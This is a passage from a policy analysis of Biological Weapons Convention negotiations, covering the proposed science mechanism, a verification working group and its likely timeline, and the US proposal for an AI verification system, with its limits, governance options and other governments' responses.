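The OPCW board's advice does not bind governments either, but the board can start work more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the organisation's Director-General set up temporary working groups after consulting the board, and the board has had one on artificial intelligence. The BWC has no director-general, and under the October draft a similar group could start only if no state party objected and enough funding came in. The OPCW's experience is therefore better evidence that governments can accept independent experts than that the BWC mechanism could respond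 quickly to AI.

The mechanism could also be short-lived. In February some delegates wanted it to continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, while others wanted each conference to renew it. The August text requires renewal, so a single objection could end the mechanism in 2032 if the disputed words "by consensus" stay in. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom wanted to delete those words, arguing that the conference's rules already cover how it makes decisions.

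On the fastest schedule, the Reporting Committee would have sent governments four yearly reports by the end of 2031, and the Eleventh Review Conference could judge whether they were worth the money. A government that disliked a finding on AI could still refuse to renew the mechanism, but it would also lose advice on everything else. If states create the mechanism without start-up rules, the conference might have to decide on renewal before the committee has met.

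## Verification and the US proposal for an AI system

The science mechanism's advice to governments would treat AI partly as a threat. AI could also help detect violations, and in September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for that purpose. The obvious place to discuss this proposal within the Convention is the verification working group, which states parties have not yet created.

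### What the group would discuss

CBW Events recorded a "clear consensus" in February 2026 that the Tenth Review Conference should establish this group. It also reported that many delegates had already backed twenty working days a year in August 2025, and that some wanted to make the group a priority. At that rate, a group meeting from 2028 to 2031 would have eighty days before the Eleventh Review Conference, compared with the sixty that the present Working Group received for seven topics. The October 2025 draft still had the figure of twenty in brackets and left the years blank.

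Under that draft, the group would "develop with a view to establishing" measures to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter violations. The Ninth Review Conference used the same words in 2022 for the science and cooperation mechanisms, and neither exists yet. The BWC Working Group's draft gave the new group seven subjects:

- on-site and off-site methods of verification;
- mandatory declarations, and how they would fit with the reports states already file;
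- scientific developments that could affect proposed measures or make new ones possible;
- combinations of measures;
- institutions, possibly including a new agency;
- rapid investigation of alleged violations;
- training experts in every region, so that a pool of them is ready when needed.

AI is not on the list, but it clearly fits under the third subject.

On 21 August 2026, delegates replaced two of the list's sub-paragraphs with three that follow Article I of the Convention. According to the United Nations transcript, these cover prohibited activities, agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch facilitator told the plenary that he had kept the wording general to avoid prescribing what experts should discuss.

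The October draft also set conditions for any measure. The measure should produce timely, credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance, be adaptable to new threats, and not harm national security, intellectual property or economic development. An inspector who sees enough of a vaccine plant to rule out weapons work may also see the company's trade secrets, so the group would spend much of its time on how to balance these conditions.

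CBW Events reported that in December 2025 delegates also discussed how outside experts might take part. Their help would matter a great deal for an AI system, because few diplomats could examine one without it.

### Why a binding measure must wait

The group could agree on a measure but could not adopt it. Its report would contain recommendations, like the report that the present Working Group is trying to finish. A legally binding measure would have to go through these steps:

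1. The Tenth Review Conference creates the group, probably in December 2027.
2. The group meets from 2028 and adopts a report by consensus, perhaps in 2031.
3. The Eleventh Review Conference, due by 2032, decides what to do with the report.
4. States negotiate a protocol or an amendment.
5. Each government decides whether to accept it.

If negotiations began in early 2033 and lasted as long as the failed protocol talks, they would end in 2039 at the earliest. A politically binding measure could skip the last two steps. For example, the Eleventh Review Conference could decide that all states should report on certain laboratories in a common format from 2033.

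A decision before 2032 is possible but unlikely. The group could finish early, and a majority of states parties could then request a Special Conference to consider its report. In the 1990s, the experts' report on verification took a year to reach such a conference, so a report at the end of 2029 might lead to a decision in late 2030. But the group would first have to reach consensus in two years on a subject that has divided governments for a quarter of a century.

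### What the United States has proposed

On 23 September 2025, Trump announced to the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a writer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. The post compares the recording with Trump's usual delivery and concludes that he read the passage on verification from a script, which suggests that the administration as a whole had approved it. He then improvised about AI in general. Neither the White House nor the State Department released a document explaining the plan.

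Diplomats heard nothing more in public for over two months. Days before the Working Group's December session, the US mission in Geneva briefed several states parties. One participant left thinking the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked a concrete vision.

The main presentation followed on 15 December, at a lunchtime side event on the annual meeting's only day. The US flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is, how it can help against biological weapons, and what this means for efforts to strengthen the Convention. Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, gave the keynote. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy joined him.

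The Trench lists several uses for AI that DiNanno described. AI could improve the confidence-building reports and help governments compile them. It could flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and help trace who was responsible. It could also improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that companies do not supply the wrong customers with material for making a pathogen. He added that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". In his last paragraph, which dealt with verification itself, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI.

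American under secretaries rarely speak at BWC meetings, so the visit was a sign of political interest. But this one spoke at a side event, which creates no commitment and gives delegates no text to consider. The earlier senior visitors mentioned in The Trench, including Hillary Clinton in 2011, addressed the conference itself.

The United States held another side event on the subject in Geneva on 19 August 2026, this time with Germany. UNODA's programme lists it as "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools". The panel was to cover practical uses in the near term, and further uses once AI models had matured and more of the necessary data was available. Neither the title nor the description includes the word "verification".

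In less than a year, the public description changed from a verification system to possible support for verification, and then to tools for carrying out the treaty. This may be a sensible way to start with the easier tasks, but it may also mean that officials have found no workable plan for the system Trump announced.

The proposal had not become a negotiating text by the August 2026 session. The United States submitted no working paper on it in December 2025, according to The Trench. CBW Events reported that Iran had submitted the only working paper for the August session by the day it opened. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* lists no American paper for February or August, although its catalogue is incomplete.

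The United States seems more interested in supplying technology than in accepting new treaty duties, though it has not said so. Its delegation has tried to narrow the verification group's mandate, which suggests this preference.

### How such a system might work

Neither Trump nor the December speakers explained what the system would check, whose data it would use, who would run it or what would happen if it found something suspicious. DiNanno's list does suggest likely sources of data, and a hypothetical case shows what a system could do with them.

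Suppose a government reports that one of its laboratories makes animal vaccines. The system compares that report with the laboratory's scientific papers, patents, equipment imports and orders for synthetic DNA. It flags that the laboratory has bought far more fermentation capacity than its vaccine production could use. An analyst then has to work out whether the laboratory is planning to expand, making something else or breaking the treaty.

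Software could do the first part of this much faster than people, and in many languages. It would strengthen off-site measures such as declarations and the monitoring of publications, but it would not carry out the on-site measures that the VEREX experts found useful in combination with off-site ones.

The last step of the example is the hardest because the Convention's main test is purpose. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025), a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon. Some specialists therefore increasingly believe that true verification may be impossible. Others are enthusiastic about what AI could contribute, but according to Fluegel, none of them expects it to solve the verification problem alone.

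False alarms would add to the difficulty. If the system monitored 10,000 laboratories, five of which worked on weapons, it might catch four of the five and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the rest. It would then produce about 104 alerts, 100 of them false. This would still greatly help an inspectorate, which could visit 104 sites instead of 10,000. But the Convention has no inspectorate, so governments would have to resolve the alerts by asking one another questions.

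Missing data could be just as misleading. Many states do not file complete confidence-building reports, and open countries publish far more about their biological research than secretive ones. A system that learned mainly from published material might raise more questions about Germany than about a government that publishes almost nothing. India wants verification to be non-discriminatory and could reasonably object to this bias.

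AI developers are likely to improve their models faster than governments improve this data.

### Secret data, unexplained results and control

Richard Guthrie assumed that Trump meant a shared system and raised two objections to it in CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). If governments trained the system on classified information, secrets might leak through it. He also asked whether governments would trust a global system, since people usually cannot see how an AI system reached a particular output.

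The first objection is serious, but a government could avoid the problem by keeping its intelligence out of the shared system and using it separately to check the system's results. The system would then have less information than the best-informed governments, but it might still be useful to the many countries with no intelligence on foreign laboratories.

Whether the second objection rules out the system depends on what the system has to produce. If it only reported that a country was in breach, no accused government would accept the result, and few others should. If it cited a customs record and a published paper that did not match a country's declaration, anyone could check the documents without knowing how the software had found them. States parties could therefore require the system to cite evidence that people can examine, and forbid it to decide whether a country is in breach.

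That would not fully solve the problem, because nobody could see what the system had overlooked. A clean result might mean that a country had complied, that it had hidden its work well, or that someone had adjusted the software to ignore it.

The last possibility makes control of the system the most difficult question. States parties have at least three options, each with an obvious drawback:

- **The United States runs it.** This would be quickest, but other governments would have to trust a rival or an ally to treat its own laboratories like everyone else's.
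- **The Convention's secretariat runs it.** The result would have more authority. But the Implementation Support Unit has four posts and no mandate to judge compliance, so it would need staff, money and a new decision by states parties.
- **Each government runs its own.** No one would have to hand over control, but the systems would produce conflicting results, and poorer countries might have none.

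Publishing the software and its data would let governments repeat one another's checks, but it would also let a violator test and revise its cover story until the software raised no alert. States parties could instead let a small group of experts from different regions inspect the system in confidence, though they would first have to agree on the experts, which has already been difficult for the science mechanism.

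American officials have only partly answered these objections. At the December event, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how the United States would prepare AI for verification, ensure that it worked and prevent a loss of confidence in it. According to The Trench, the panel sidestepped the questions. DiNanno acknowledged that AI raises political, legal and technical problems. A scientific adviser from the Energy Department said that new tools would keep replacing old ones and that their reliability would depend on data quality. Both points are reasonable, but neither resolves the question of control.

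### How other governments have responded

Two days after the speech, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov supported using AI to verify compliance, according to Devdiscourse's *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons*. Fluegel notes that Russia called the proposal "brilliant", which he saw as an opportunity because Russia has often obstructed BWC meetings.

Russia's praise did not commit it to anything, and its procedural objections closed the annual meeting on the day DiNanno spoke. Russia has also accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, in what Fluegel describes as a disinformation campaign, and it wants states to declare their military laboratories abroad. Russia would probably ask for any system to cover these laboratories and would have little reason to accept an American system's finding that they were harmless.

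China set out its general position on verification in an arms control paper on 27 November 2025, calling for a "legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism" (quoted in CBW Events). China could support AI as one part of such a protocol, but voluntary American tools alone would fall well short of its request. A protocol is also the subject the United States has been most reluctant to discuss.

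Iran has also pressed for a legally binding instrument with verification. Its past positions suggest that it would resist any voluntary system that looked like a replacement for one. After this year's war, it also seems very unlikely to give data on its laboratories to an American-run system.

Germany gave the initiative practical support by co-hosting the August event. This shows interest in using AI tools to carry out the treaty, but it is not an endorsement of Trump's verification system. The Netherlands has focused on the mandate of the working group where such a system could be discussed.

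### Three routes into the Convention

The United States could take its proposal to the new working group, offer the technology to willing governments or negotiate a separate agreement.

| Route | Earliest realistic start | Who would be bound | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the new group | 2028 | Nobody | Nothing until a conference acts on the group's report |
| Conference decision after those talks | 2032 | All states parties, politically | For example, reporting in a common format and answering questions about discrepancies |
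| Protocol or amendment after those talks | About 2040 | States that accept it, legally | Possibly declarations, data-sharing and access to sites |
| Voluntary national offer | 2027 | The provider and users, as far as they agree | The terms of the offer |
| Separate agreement | When enough governments are willing | Its members, legally or politically | Whatever they negotiate |

**The new group** is the only route in which all states parties would help design the system. They could decide who controls it and what counts as evidence before anyone had to supply data. This route is also the slowest, and one government could block the group's report. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to. The group would have to decide what states must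 declare and who may check their declarations before software could be of much use.

Under a separate agreement, a dozen governments could accept legal duties to one another without needing consensus among all the states parties. They could pool their data, run one AI system and allow visits to any laboratory it flagged. But a country with something to hide would not join, and governments outside the agreement would have no duty to answer the members' questions. Developing countries might also see the agreement as another club of rich states unless its members shared the technology.

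Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Such an agreement would restrict what people do with AI, whereas a verification agreement would use AI to examine laboratories. Both would need cooperation from governments that distrust one another.

The United States could offer other governments software, for voluntary use, to help them compile their confidence-building reports and find gaps in them. It would not need anyone's permission to begin. Fluegel suggests also supplying American AI tools for biomedical science, which would help the United States meet its cooperation duties under Article X and open a market for its technology. Governments with few specialists would gain the most. They might also come to depend on an American supplier,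 so the terms would need to cover who keeps their data and what happens if the United States withdraws the service.

This would be assistance rather than verification. The October draft likewise treats voluntary transparency measures as useful input but no substitute for verification. The United States also needs no treaty to run its own system on public information about other countries. It could raise its findings in consultations under Article V, but other governments would treat them as American allegations.

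The voluntary route could still prepare for the formal one. The October draft encourages states to try out verification measures with industry and send the results to the new group. In 2027, the United States and Germany could follow the example of the early 1990s practice inspections and ask independent scientists to hide invented violations in the records of cooperating laboratories. One team would search for the violations with AI and another without it, and each would report how many it found, how many false alarms it raised and what evidence it had. The group could then begin in 2028 with measured results, including the failures.
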